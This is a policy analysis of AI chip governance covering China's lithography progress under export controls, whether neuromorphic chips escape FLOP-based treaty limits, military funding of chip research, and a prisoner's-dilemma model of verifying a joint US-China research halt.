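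In October 2026 a Chinese startup, Langdao Silex, presented a prototype EUV light source. The company said that 90% of the components were Chinese and promised a commercial product in three to five years. A light source is only one part of a lithography machine, and this one performs far below what a factory needs, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). The experts Jo consulted doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years.

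Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States to lift its restrictions. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says state-backed projects also need results to attract more money. Ahn says China announced a DUV machine several years ago, but he has not heard of a factory using it for mass production. The July production run is a reason not to dismiss every Chinese claim in this field, but making a few DUV machines does not show that China is close to making an EUV machine.

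### Have the controls bought time?

Supporters of the controls can point to how far China still lags in chipmaking. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without foreign tools China probably could not make its own advanced chips for years. Nvidia and AMD's applications to sell 3.4 million chips also suggest that Chinese companies want far more computing power than domestic suppliers can provide. On this view, China's progress comes largely from gaps in the controls. The Office of Representative Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* blames the mismatch between American and allied rules.

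ASML argues that a blockade would backfire by speeding up China's toolmakers, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. ASML has an interest in this conclusion because it earns about a fifth of its revenue in China, but the mechanism is plausible. A factory that can buy a proven Dutch machine has little reason to risk its output on an untested Chinese one. If the factory fears losing access to Dutch machines or repairs, it has a reason to buy the Chinese machine and help the manufacturer improve it. Three of the five companies that the MATCH Act singles out are the first customers for the new DUV machine.

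Both sides could be right about different periods. Controls could leave China short of chips for ten years while also steering money to the domestic chip industry that eventually ends the shortage.

China planned to build its own chip industry before the export controls, which makes it harder to attribute that industry to them. Made in China 2025, an industrial programme announced in 2015, set a target of meeting 70% of the country's chip demand with domestic production by 2025. A Shanghai company had been working on lithography machines since 2002, and SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips before the October 2022 rule. China would clearly have pursued self-sufficiency without the controls, but they may have made Chinese chipmakers more willing to buy domestic tools before those tools were as good as foreign ones.

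Purchasing records would be the best evidence on that question. If Chinese factories were already switching to domestic tools at a steady rate and continued at that rate after each new rule, the controls probably made little difference. A jump in switching after each rule, especially for the types of tools it covered, would support ASML's argument. The comparison should begin before 2019, because data from 2021 would not show how Chinese companies behaved without controls. By the end of 2020, the Dutch government had already blocked an EUV sale to SMIC and the United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC.

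Comparing tools that are similarly difficult to make but faced different restrictions could also help show whether controls caused the progress. James reports that Chinese companies have advanced much further in etching and deposition, which remove and add material on a wafer, than in lithography. If controls caused most of the progress, one might expect the fastest gains where foreign supply was tightest. EUV lithography does not fit that pattern, but this may be because it is exceptionally difficult.

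If Japan stopped supplying parts for China's DUV machines, the result would be a more direct test. A collapse in production would show that the controls still have considerable force, but if Chinese suppliers replaced the parts within a year or two, the second supply chain would already be hard to stop from outside.

That second supply chain would matter to a joint agreement even if its machines stayed worse than ASML's. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies partly on controlling sales of chipmaking equipment, but if China made its own, it could expand its chip factories without imports. That would shorten its breakout time, and inspectors would have to monitor the companies that make the equipment as well as the factories that use it.

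## Are brain-inspired chips harder to restrict?

Controls on lithography machines work best against chips that need the newest machines. Most neuromorphic chips do not, and many are made with manufacturing processes that are ten or more years old. Some also compute in ways that are hard to express in FLOP, the unit most proposed limits use. In these respects, such chips would be harder to restrict than GPUs, although governments so far have much less reason to restrict them.

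### How a spiking chip computes

A spiking chip contains many copies of a simple circuit that imitates a nerve cell, or neuron. Each connection between two neurons, called a synapse, has a weight that determines how strongly one affects the other. Each neuron also has a running total, its potential. In the most common design, the chip repeats this calculation at every time step:

new potential = leak × old potential + weights of the inputs that just fired

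The leak is a number slightly below 1, so the effect of old inputs fades. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron fires. It sends a brief signal, called a spike, to the neurons it connects to, and its potential drops back to its starting value.

Suppose the leak is 0.9, the threshold is 1, and a single input with a weight of 0.4 fires every step. The potential rises from 0 to 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.08, so the neuron fires at the third step. If the input fires only every other step, the neuron does not fire until the seventh. So the timing of spikes matters as well as their number.

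*Darwin3* (2023) describes how a Chinese chip of that name does this in hardware. Each spike crosses the chip as a small data packet with an address. The receiving core, which handles up to 4,096 neurons, looks up the target neuron and the connection's weight, then adds the weight to that neuron's input. At each new time step, the core spends about four clock cycles updating each neuron. If a neuron fires, the core looks up where its connections lead and sends out new packets. A neuron that doesn't fire still takes those cycles but sends nothing, so the chip's energy use depends mainly on how many neurons fire.

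A GPU stores a neural network as tables of weights and multiplies them by the inputs at the pace of its clock. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it normally performs a million multiplications and additions, even if most of the inputs are zero. A spiking chip has to process only the connections from inputs that fire, so if 20 of the 1,000 fire, it processes 20,000 connections. This saving disappears if the network needs many time steps to reach an answer. With 20 inputs firing in each of 50 steps, the spiking chip also performs a million operations.

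### Spiking chips and related designs

IBM's TrueNorth, Intel's Loihi and Loihi 2, and Darwin3 all have circuits built for spiking neurons. SpiNNaker, designed by the British engineer Steve Furber, uses many small general-purpose processors to simulate the neurons in software.

IBM's NorthPole places memory beside processing, as the brain does, but runs ordinary neural networks. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues at IBM explain in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (2025) that the chip holds all of a model's weights in its own memory, so unlike a GPU, it does not have to keep fetching them from separate memory chips. NorthPole only runs models that developers have already trained on other hardware.

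A chip from Peking University goes further and calculates inside the memory cells. The cells' electrical conductance drifts over time, which engineers usually regard as a defect. According to Guangming Daily's *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026), the team found that the drift was predictable enough to use for part of the calculation.

### What the largest systems can do

The largest American system is Hala Point, which Intel built from 1,152 Loihi 2 chips for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. It has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, is the size of a microwave oven and draws at most 2,600 watts. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, so Hala Point has about 1% as many neurons but only about 0.01% as many synapses. Intel says it can run ordinary neural networks at up to 20 quadrillion operations per second, roughly the peak 8-bit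 speed of ten H100s.

Sandia also has a machine that uses the second-generation SpiNNaker2 chip and simulates about 175 million neurons, according to The Next Platform's *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System*. A much larger machine in Dresden, Germany, is designed to simulate 5 billion, a figure that eeNews Europe's *World's largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* bases on 1,000 neurons for each of about 5 million processor cores. Leipzig University has ordered a system with about 650,000 cores for drug discovery. At the same ratio it would simulate 650 million neurons, yet Silicon Saxony's *SpiNNcloud Expands in Germany with Leipzig University AI and HPC System* (2025) gives a capacity of at least 10.5 billion for the manufacturer's server system. The number depends partly on how simple a neuron the programmer chooses, so a treaty that limited neuron counts would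 have to define a standard neuron.

China's largest system is Darwin Monkey, which has 960 Darwin3 chips and more than 2 billion neurons. It draws about 2,000 watts, as much as an electric kettle. Zhejiang University's *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025) reports that Darwin Monkey has run a model based on DeepSeek that can solve mathematical problems, but gives no size or test scores for the model. The machine also simulates the brains of worms, zebrafish, mice and macaques.

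The quality of such simulations varies. *DarwinWafer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a related device that joins 64 Darwin3 chips on one silicon wafer and uses 100 watts. On a scale where 1 means that the simulated brain's connections match biological data perfectly, the zebrafish simulation scored 0.90, but the mouse simulation scored only 0.65.

None of these systems has trained a frontier-scale AI model. Published language results for spiking chips involve much smaller models, and the chips run these models but do not train them. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 370 million parameters (the internal numbers set in training) adapted to run on Loihi 2. In preliminary results, the chip produced text up to three times as fast as a small GPU running comparable models, using half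 the energy.

Larger spiking language models exist, but their developers trained them on GPUs. The larger of the two models in *SpikingBrain* (2025) has 76 billion parameters. The team trained both on a cluster of several hundred GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, and used less than 2% of the usual amount of data because they started from existing models. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) gives a theoretical estimate that the smaller model could cut the energy used for calculation by a factor of more than 40.

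Neuromorphic chips have done better on narrow tasks. Chik (2026) reported in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* that the Peking University chip reconstructed the folded surface of the brain up to 478 times as fast as an Nvidia A100, a GPU that went on sale in 2020. It was 4 to 36 times as fast as the best specialised processors. The result concerns one family of equations, so it is little guide to how such a chip would handle a language model.

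### Would limits based on FLOP miss them?

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that AI rules rest on three assumptions that neuromorphic chips break: that more FLOP means more capability and risk, that regulators can inspect a model's weights because the weights stay fixed, and that training happens before use, on data the developer can document.

Kashif and colleagues draw their evidence on FLOP mainly from NorthPole. In a test by Appuswamy, DeBole and colleagues (2024) at IBM, 16 NorthPole cards running a 3-billion-parameter model produced 28,356 tokens (pieces of words) per second, and 72.7 times as many tokens per unit of energy as an H100. Kashif and colleagues estimate that NorthPole needed about a hundredth as many operations, and infer that FLOP-based thresholds cannot capture gains like this.

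That estimate is hard to accept, because both chips ran the same kind of model and had to do the same multiplications. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so NorthPole performed roughly 170 trillion operations per second. The test conditions also favoured NorthPole in the energy comparison. It served 28 requests at once and calculated with 4-bit numbers, while the H100 used 16-bit numbers for part of the work and served one request at a time, which leaves most of a GPU idle.

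IBM describes NorthPole's performance in ordinary units. A rack of 288 cards performs 60 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, as much as about 30 H100s, and draws 30 kilowatts. A little over half a rack would exceed the 16 H100s that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows outside monitored facilities. A single card is slow enough to fall below most export thresholds, with a total processing performance of only about 1,700, compared with 15,800 for an H100. A rule that added up the performance of all the cards in a building would still cover it.

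The argument is stronger for true spiking chips. DarwinWafer performs up to 64 trillion synaptic operations per second, each of which delivers one spike across one connection. If each counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, DarwinWafer would be about a fifteenth as fast as an H100. But if only 2% of the neurons fire at a time, as in the earlier example, a GPU might have to do 50 times as many operations to get the same result, and DarwinWafer would then match about three H100s. A regulator would need to know which network the chip was running to decide which figure to use.

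For now, this problem affects limits on training less. SpikingBrain's developers trained it on GPUs, so inspectors could have counted the FLOP in the usual way. The draft treaty's separate limit on further training of existing models would cover work like theirs if that work used enough compute.

The assumption of fixed weights holds for some chips but not others. Many spiking chips can strengthen a connection when one neuron fires just before another, so the network changes while in use. A certificate issued at the factory might then describe a network that no longer exists a month later. But four of the 14 chips that *Darwin3* compares, including TrueNorth, cannot learn in this way, and NorthPole's weights do not change in use either.

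Continuous learning also makes training hard to separate from use. A heart monitor could adapt to its wearer using signals that nobody had recorded or labelled, so its maker could not document the training data. This is a serious problem for privacy and medical safety laws, such as those Kashif and colleagues discuss. It matters less for a treaty on advanced AI, because a heart monitor learns far too little to come near the capabilities such a treaty is meant to prevent.

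Kashif and colleagues suggest two other measures. One is the energy a chip uses for each answer on a standard test. Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while GPUs use 10 to 30. The other is the share of a chip's connections that change during a given period, which would show whether it was still learning. A regulator could not use either measure to determine how capable the network had become.

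### Four facts that affect feasibility

**Manufacturing.** Of the chips below, only Loihi 2 needs EUV lithography. Three would fall outside the draft treaty because their processes are older than its 28-nanometre cutoff.

| Chip | Type | Process | Advanced enough for the draft treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | Spiking, in software | 130 nm | No |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Spiking, partly analogue | 65 nm | No |
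| Peking University's chip | Calculates in memory | 40 nm | No |
| TrueNorth | Spiking | 28 nm | Yes |
| SpiNNaker2 | Spiking, in software | 22 nm | Yes |
| Darwin3 | Spiking | 22 nm | Yes |
| Loihi | Spiking | 14 nm | Yes |
| NorthPole | Ordinary networks | 12 nm | Yes |
| Loihi 2 | Spiking | Intel 4, similar to 7 nm | Yes |

Governments can still restrict these chips to some extent, even though they are made with older processes. SpiNNaker2, Darwin3 and NorthPole all use processes from GlobalFoundries, an American company, so the US government could interrupt three leading projects with an order to a single firm. The designers could switch to another foundry, but they would have to adapt their circuits to its process. China is the most likely to manage this, because its new lithography machines can print 28-nanometre features in one exposure.

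Doing without advanced manufacturing also means using many more chips. NorthPole needs no high-bandwidth memory, which removes another point of control, but each chip can store only 224 megabytes. DeBole and colleagues calculate that a model with 120 billion parameters would need 440 cards in two racks. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up about 60 gigabytes and would fit in the memory of one H100. A state using such chips to evade a treaty would have to make a very large number of them, which inspectors might notice.

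The field is small but widely dispersed. Intel made its earlier Loihi systems available to hundreds of researchers, according to The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes The Neuromorphic AI Envelope With Hala Point "Supercomputer"* (2024), and any qualified group can join its research community for free. Silicon Saxony (2024) reported that dozens of groups in 23 countries use the first SpiNNaker. Governments could reach the few organisations that make the hardware much more easily than the people who use it. Some of those governments also fund the work. The American nuclear weapons agency funds Sandia's research with SpiNNaker2, and DARPA's SyNAPSE programme supported TrueNorth.

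Spiking chips suit devices that must run for a long time on little power. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a vision chip, Speck, that typically uses 0.7 to 15 milliwatts. Intel says Ericsson researchers have used Loihi 2 in work to make telephone networks more efficient. The Peking University team hopes its chip will help surgeons navigate the brain and doctors detect Alzheimer's disease early. A ban broad enough to cover every neuromorphic chip would also stop this civilian work, although none of it needs a large machine.

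Existing export controls already cover some of these chips. For decades, international export lists have included an entry for "neural computers", numbered 4A004 in both Europe and the United States. A Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rule made a minor edit to the American version. The European text defines neural computers as devices that mimic neurons and have hardware that can change the strength and number of connections in response to earlier data.

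That wording seems to fit chips that learn, such as Loihi 2 and Darwin3, but not TrueNorth or NorthPole. SpiNNaker's makers could argue that its software does the learning. Kashif and colleagues warn that export controls with compute thresholds may miss neuromorphic chips altogether. This older entry has no threshold. Its coverage depends on whether the chip itself learns, and they say on-chip learning also makes the chips hard to audit.

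The entry means exporters may need a licence, but it does not stop anyone from doing research. European rules also cover the know-how for developing neural computers, but they exempt published work and basic science. Governments have shown little interest in updating the entry. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) describes 2025 additions to the EU list that cover quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, but none specific to neuromorphic chips.

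### Restrict now or wait for evidence?

Companies and their customers would lose little if brain-inspired chips were restricted early. Intel has not turned Hala Point or its predecessors into commercial products, and Kashif and colleagues describe a young supply chain with small production runs. No neuromorphic company has Nvidia's revenue or influence over governments. If these chips later become standard parts of cars and medical devices, their makers and customers will have much more to lose from a ban.

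The reason to act early would be the risk of a sudden improvement outside the factories that inspectors watch. If a chip made on a 22-nanometre process could train models with a fiftieth of the energy GPUs need, a hidden site that now requires 10 megawatts could run on 200 kilowatts. Governments would have little time to respond if the design were already public and many foundries could make it.

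No experiment has come close to showing this. The energy savings reported so far come from running models, and most involve small networks or special tasks. A ban would require governments to define a neuromorphic chip before anyone knows which design, if any, will matter. A narrow definition based on spikes would leave out NorthPole and the Peking University chip, while a broad one based on placing memory beside processing could cover ordinary processors, which also keep some memory nearby. Researchers could still design spiking networks on GPUs, as SpikingBrain's developers did.

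Waiting is therefore the better policy for research for now, provided governments decide in advance what would change their minds. A reasonable trigger would be a neuromorphic system that trained a language model from scratch, matched a GPU-trained model of the same size and used much less energy. Governments could also make inexpensive preparations now, such as requiring owners to register large systems by power use as well as speed. Makers could build in the records of weight changes that Kashif and colleagues propose.

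Past projects give a rough idea of how much warning governments would have. Intel announced its Loihi 2 chip in September 2021 and Hala Point, a large machine built from it, in April 2024. Zhejiang University's team first tested its Darwin3 chip in December 2022 and unveiled the large machine built from it, Darwin Monkey, in August 2025. Both projects took a little over two and a half years to go from a working chip to a large machine. A well-funded company could probably move faster, and a military laboratory might not announce the chip at all.

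## How much does military funding drive AI hardware?

Armed forces pay for some chip research, but in the United States their share of the funding is now small. The armed forces obstruct limits on this research less through their funding than through secrecy and their demand for a few kinds of chip that commercial buyers do not want.

### American defence budgets and commercial spending

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) asked Congress for $343.7 billion for research, development and testing in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 Defense Budget*, 2026).

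Much of that money would not pay for research in the ordinary sense. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) includes $54.6 billion for a drone warfare group and $41.8 billion for strengthening defence suppliers, most of it for critical minerals. MeriTalk reported $25.7 billion for science and technology, the department's name for earlier-stage research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky long-term research for the military, would receive $5.0 billion.

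Only a small part of this, about $2.2 billion in fiscal 2025, concerns chips. That is the sum of four items in the department's tables: $934 million for securing trustworthy microelectronics, $769 million for DARPA's two electronics lines, $400 million for a programme called the Microelectronics Commons and $133 million for a smaller supply programme.

That total includes work unrelated to AI chips. The budget-data company HigherGov describes DARPA's larger electronics line as also covering sensors, photonics and algorithms. But the total excludes any chip research in the classified programmes, which received $35.3 billion that year. Later years are hard to compare because the tables now group DARPA's work under broader headings.

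| Money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon research lines for chips and electronics | $2.2 billion | Fiscal 2025, actual |
| DARPA, all subjects | $5.0 billion | Fiscal 2027, requested |
| Pentagon science and technology, all subjects | $25.7 billion | Fiscal 2027, requested |
| Pentagon AI and joint command systems | $58.5 billion | Fiscal 2027, requested |
| Research at TSMC and ASML | About $13 billion | 2025 |
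| Nvidia's sales | $115.8 billion | August to October 2026 |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, much of it on data centres | About $400 billion | 2025 |

TSMC and ASML alone spent about six times as much on research as the Pentagon spent on all its identifiable budget lines for chips. Ending the Pentagon's funding in 2025 would hardly have affected the companies behind Nvidia's processors.

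The Pentagon could become a much more important buyer of computing. The $58.5 billion for AI and command systems includes $46 billion for what the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls sovereign AI infrastructure. The department says it now buys clusters of GPUs piecemeal and wants large, government-owned computing centres. At the end of 2025, AI computing power cost an average of roughly $11,000 per H100-equivalent. Half of the $46 billion, if spent on chips at that price, would buy about two million H100-equivalents, somewhat more than OpenAI was using then. But $46 billion is only about five weeks of Nvidia's sales.

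Congress may not provide the $46 billion, which is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wants lawmakers to pass separately from the ordinary budget. President Trump renewed the request on 12 November, but Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, reported that it was unclear whether enough Republicans supported it. A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate's bill would move nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*, emphasises munitions, missile defence, fighter aircraft and drones.

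### China's chip funds and its military

China publishes its total military spending but not what its armed forces spend on chips. Most of the state's known support for the chip industry comes from civilian bodies.

| Money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Official military budget | 1.78 trillion yuan (about $246 billion) | 2025 |
| Military spending on AI, outside estimate | At least $1.6 billion a year | Based on contracts from 2020 |
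| Third national chip fund | 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) | Raised in 2024, to invest over many years |
| Alibaba's plan for cloud and AI infrastructure | 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) | Three years from 2025 |

The chip fund, often called the Big Fund, buys shares in chipmakers and their suppliers. Its investors include the finance ministry and the largest state banks. Earlier rounds in 2014 and 2019 raised about 139 billion and 204 billion yuan. So even in China, one company's three-year plan is larger than the capital of the state's latest fund.

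Researchers at Georgetown University based the estimate of military AI spending on published contracts. In a later study of Chinese military purchase records, the same research centre identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. Chinese forces were apparently buying commercial chips through middlemen instead of paying for their own designs. But published records leave out secret contracts, and American export controls have since made such purchases harder.

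China's policy of **military-civil fusion** makes it hard to separate military from civilian spending. Under it, private companies can bid for military contracts, universities do both military and civilian research, and military laboratories pass inventions to industry. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and has chaired the commission in charge of it since 2017.

The chip designer Phytium, for example, makes processors for both office computers and supercomputers built with China's National University of Defense Technology. TSMC manufactured Phytium's chips until April 2021, when the United States restricted Phytium because of its military links. A ban covering only military chip research would have required inspectors to decide which of Phytium's engineers were working for the armed forces.

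Some American officials infer from China's policy of military-civil fusion that any Chinese technology company is effectively part of the military. In a 2021 study for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai found that the policy was much patchier in practice and that Chinese officials struggled to make civilian and military organisations cooperate. The United States also mixes military and civilian aims. DARPA lists both national security and commercial uses among the goals of its chip packaging programme.

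### What defence money has changed

Military buyers had the most influence over chips when there were hardly any other buyers. Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959, mostly with their own money, but early circuits were too expensive for civilian products. The US Air Force bought them for its Minuteman II missile, and NASA bought them for the Apollo guidance computer. In 1962 military customers bought nearly all American output, at an average price of $50 per circuit. By 1968 the price had fallen to $2.33 and the military share to 37%. Defence purchases over those years totalled about $400 million. Without them, companies would probably still have reached mass production, but several years later.

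The Pentagon had much less success when it tried to get ahead of an established industry. It spent about $1 billion between 1980 and 1990 on the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme, because it thought commercial companies were neglecting the fast signal processing that weapons needed. By the end, commercial processors had overtaken the programme's chips. Its most useful result was VHDL, a circuit-description language that engineers still use. Industry built faster chips anyway, but a common design language might have taken longer without the programme.

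Sematech, a research consortium of 14 American companies, began in 1987, when Japanese chipmakers were taking the lead. The Pentagon, mainly through DARPA, paid about half of its $200 million annual budget, roughly $850 million in total by 1996. Members used the consortium to improve manufacturing equipment and share what they learned. American companies regained market share, but economists disagree about how much credit Sematech deserves. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that members cut their combined research spending by about $300 million because they no longer duplicated each other's work, so industry was evidently already doing much of this research, though less efficiently.

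DARPA's clearest influence was on neuromorphic chips. Its SyNAPSE programme, launched in 2008, spent more than $100 million on them, about half of it at IBM. IBM used the funding to develop TrueNorth, a chip with a million artificial neurons that used about 70 milliwatts. The company had no obvious customers for it and would probably not have built it on its own. But the field did not depend on DARPA, since British research councils were already funding SpiNNaker and Intel later developed Loihi in its own laboratories.

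In 2017, DARPA announced the Electronics Resurgence Initiative to improve chips without relying on smaller transistors. It planned to spend $1.5 billion over five years. The projects included free chip design software, transistors made from carbon nanotubes, and standard connections for chiplets, which are small chips that work together in one package. Industry was also moving toward chiplets, and in 2017 AMD began selling large server processors built from several pieces of silicon. Industry was less likely to produce free design software, since the companies that sell such software had no reason to give it away.

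A DARPA timeline shows a second phase of the initiative, focused on manufacturing complex three-dimensional chips. Its main project, Next-Generation Microelectronics Manufacturing, stacks components made from different materials in one package. In July 2024, DARPA agreed with the University of Texas at Austin to set up a national centre for this work, including small-scale production (Oxford, 2024, *DARPA Launches Initiative for Next-Gen US Microelectronics Manufacturing*). DARPA committed $840 million and Texas $552 million.

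Slides from DARPA (2025) suggest that stacks of mixed materials could eventually perform 100 times as well as a flat chip, compared with 30 times for stacks of silicon alone. These figures are goals, not measurements. Commercial companies already stack silicon, for example in high-bandwidth memory, and would continue without DARPA. They have less reason to combine silicon with the materials used in radar and high-power radio, so that part of the work depends most on defence money.

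### What armed forces need and markets rarely supply

Small drones need computers that use very little power. Suppose a drone has a 75-watt-hour battery and its motors draw 150 watts. It can fly for about 26 minutes with a 25-watt computer and about 30 minutes with a one-watt computer. The drone may also have to recognise objects without help from a data centre, because an enemy can jam its radio link. Satellites also need low-power computers, because they depend on solar panels and, without air to carry heat away, must radiate it into space.

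Chips in space must also tolerate radiation. A single fast particle can change a stored 0 into a 1, and years of exposure make transistors leak current. Designers protect chips by duplicating circuits, using different materials or choosing larger transistors. Each method makes the chips slower or more expensive, and few commercial customers would pay extra for the protection. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, uses a radiation-hardened version of a desktop processor from the 1990s.

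A third need is a factory the armed forces can trust. A hostile supplier could add hidden circuits to a chip or stop deliveries during a war, so the Pentagon accredits American factories to make sensitive parts. But it buys only one or two per cent of the world's chips, which gives it little power over its suppliers. In 2018 GlobalFoundries, then the Pentagon's main source of advanced trusted chips, stopped developing its 7-nanometre process despite the American military's needs, because too few customers would pay for it.

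These requirements favour neuromorphic research. A chip that computes only when signals arrive suits a sensor that watches an empty sky for hours, and a chip that learns can adapt after its radio link fails. Many neuromorphic designs also use older manufacturing processes, which trusted American factories can handle. The US Air Force Research Laboratory worked with IBM on a system of 64 TrueNorth chips, announced in 2017.

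Low power consumption is the weakest argument for special military chips. Phone makers have spent heavily on low-power processors for years, and a drone can use a version of one. Neuromorphic chips have to beat these processors, as well as data-centre GPUs, to justify a separate supply chain. A low-power chip would still have to be made resistant to radiation for use in orbit.

Both needs appear in current budgets. The Department of War requested $23.6 billion to expand American production of many kinds of military supplies, including radiation-hardened chips and secure packaging. DARPA's *Next-Generation Microelectronics Manufacturing* (2026) describes expected benefits for soldiers, from handheld electronics to computing in space. Neither document presents these chips as a way to train frontier AI models. A treaty could therefore leave much of this work unrestricted if it defined the forbidden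 research by performance in large-scale training.

### How a small share can block a limit

The armed forces would probably want an exemption for military work in return for consenting to a halt on chip research, and governments have granted such exemptions before. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A similar clause in a halt on chip research would leave a large gap, because the same engineers and machines can serve both military and commercial customers. The Texas centre, for example, could keep improving its stacking methods under the exemption, and commercial chipmakers could adopt them as soon as the halt ended. If chipmakers were allowed to adopt them sooner, the halt would have very little effect.

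Secrecy would make the gap harder to measure. For fiscal 2027 the Department of War requested $58.7 billion for classified research programmes, about a sixth of its research request. It also asked for $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" and gave no public details beyond a promise of "disruptive capabilities". The structure of its AI work has also become less clear. After Trump ordered a change of name, the Pentagon's central AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts wanted the new office to publish more, as its predecessor had. Chinese and American negotiators would each find it difficult to trust a promise that the other country's laboratories had stopped when they could not see the programmes concerned.

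Even ordinary chips could be hard to inspect if they were on military bases. The Pentagon is leasing land on its bases to private companies for data centres, according to Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026). Some members of Congress object, and Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, reported that the House defence spending bill would require scrutiny of the plans. Foreign inspectors would need the armed forces' permission to reach a company's chips at these sites. Some of the computing in the $46 billion request would be even harder to inspect, including centres alongside American military commands abroad and equipment in movable containers.

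Defence departments can also fund a technology for years before it has customers. The Pentagon wants $1 billion to start an investment fund that would provide what it calls "patient capital" for technologies with long development cycles, including AI hardware. A neuromorphic laboratory with such a backer could survive a slump that drove private investors away.

Defence funding is often shorter-term than this suggests. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* complains that the Pentagon keeps requesting one-time payments to cover long-term needs. Almost a year after Congress passed an earlier one-time package, the department had committed only half of the money. The committee argues that companies invest in research and factories when they can expect steady orders. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has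 a Funding Problem*, adds that the war with Iran drained the accounts that pay for military AI software. His company sells such software, so he has an interest in larger budgets, but the committee's complaint also suggests that the funding is unreliable.

Governments are also becoming part-owners of chipmakers. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10% in Intel, partly in return for money it had already promised to fund secure production of military chips. A halt to AI hardware research that reduced Intel's value would now directly cost the government money, along with Intel's other shareholders.

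### What happens when governments stop paying

State funding could also make restraint easier. A government cannot easily stop private investors from funding AI chips, but it can cut its own spending, and do so quickly. The budget request for trustworthy microelectronics fell from $934 million in fiscal 2025 to $208 million in fiscal 2027, although nobody intended this as arms control.

Past cuts stopped research only where defence money had no substitute. The best example is Thinking Machines, an American company founded in 1983 to build computers with thousands of simple processors working in parallel. DARPA supported its research and helped laboratories buy its machines. When that help shrank in the early 1990s, the company could not find enough commercial customers, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Its kind of supercomputer largely disappeared, but the idea of using many simple processors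 at once returned when video games created demand for GPUs.

Sematech survived the loss of its federal funding, which ended in 1996 at the member companies' own suggestion. The companies kept the consortium going with their own money and later admitted foreign members. IBM also continued its brain-inspired work after SyNAPSE and produced NorthPole in 2023, but other parts of the Pentagon helped to pay for it, so closing one defence programme may only move the work to another.

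Commercial companies may also replace some military research money directly. Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third. Can industry compensate?* (2026) put the proposed cut for fiscal 2027 at $4.5 billion and suggested that technology companies' own research might offset some of it. The size of the cut depends on which budget lines are counted. The Pentagon's tables show basic and applied research together falling by about a fifth, from $10.3 billion to $8.2 billion. Companies are more likely to replace research on data-centre chips than on radiation-hardened ones.

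If the United States and China both withdrew military funding from AI hardware, work on mixed-material packaging and some neuromorphic chips would probably slow, but Nvidia's next processor would arrive roughly on schedule. Either government could also restore its funding in the next budget, or move it to a classified programme without telling the other.

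## Why is it hard for rival states to stop together?

The United States and China could both prefer a joint halt on chip research to a race and still end up racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple explanation. Suppose each government decides whether to halt or continue research on better AI chips. Higher numbers in this table mean better results, and the American result comes first.

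| | China halts | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **United States halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China halts, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by continuing and only 3 by halting. If China continues, the United States gets 1 by continuing and 0 by halting. The United States does better by continuing in either case, and so does China. Both therefore continue and get 1, when each could have had 3 if both had halted. Game theorists call this a **prisoner's dilemma**. A signed promise would not change these payoffs, so each government would still gain by continuing in secret.

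Inspections could change that. Suppose that inspectors catch a secret programme with probability p, and that both countries then go back to racing. The cheating government gets 1 if inspectors catch it and 4 if they don't:

expected result of cheating = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating has no advantage once p, the chance of being caught, reaches one in three. That is fairly easy to reach, because a long project gives inspectors many opportunities. A one-in-twenty chance of discovery each quarter adds up to 34% over two years. But the more leaders value having better chips alone, the higher p must be. If they valued that at 10 instead of 4, inspectors would need a 78% chance of catching a breach.

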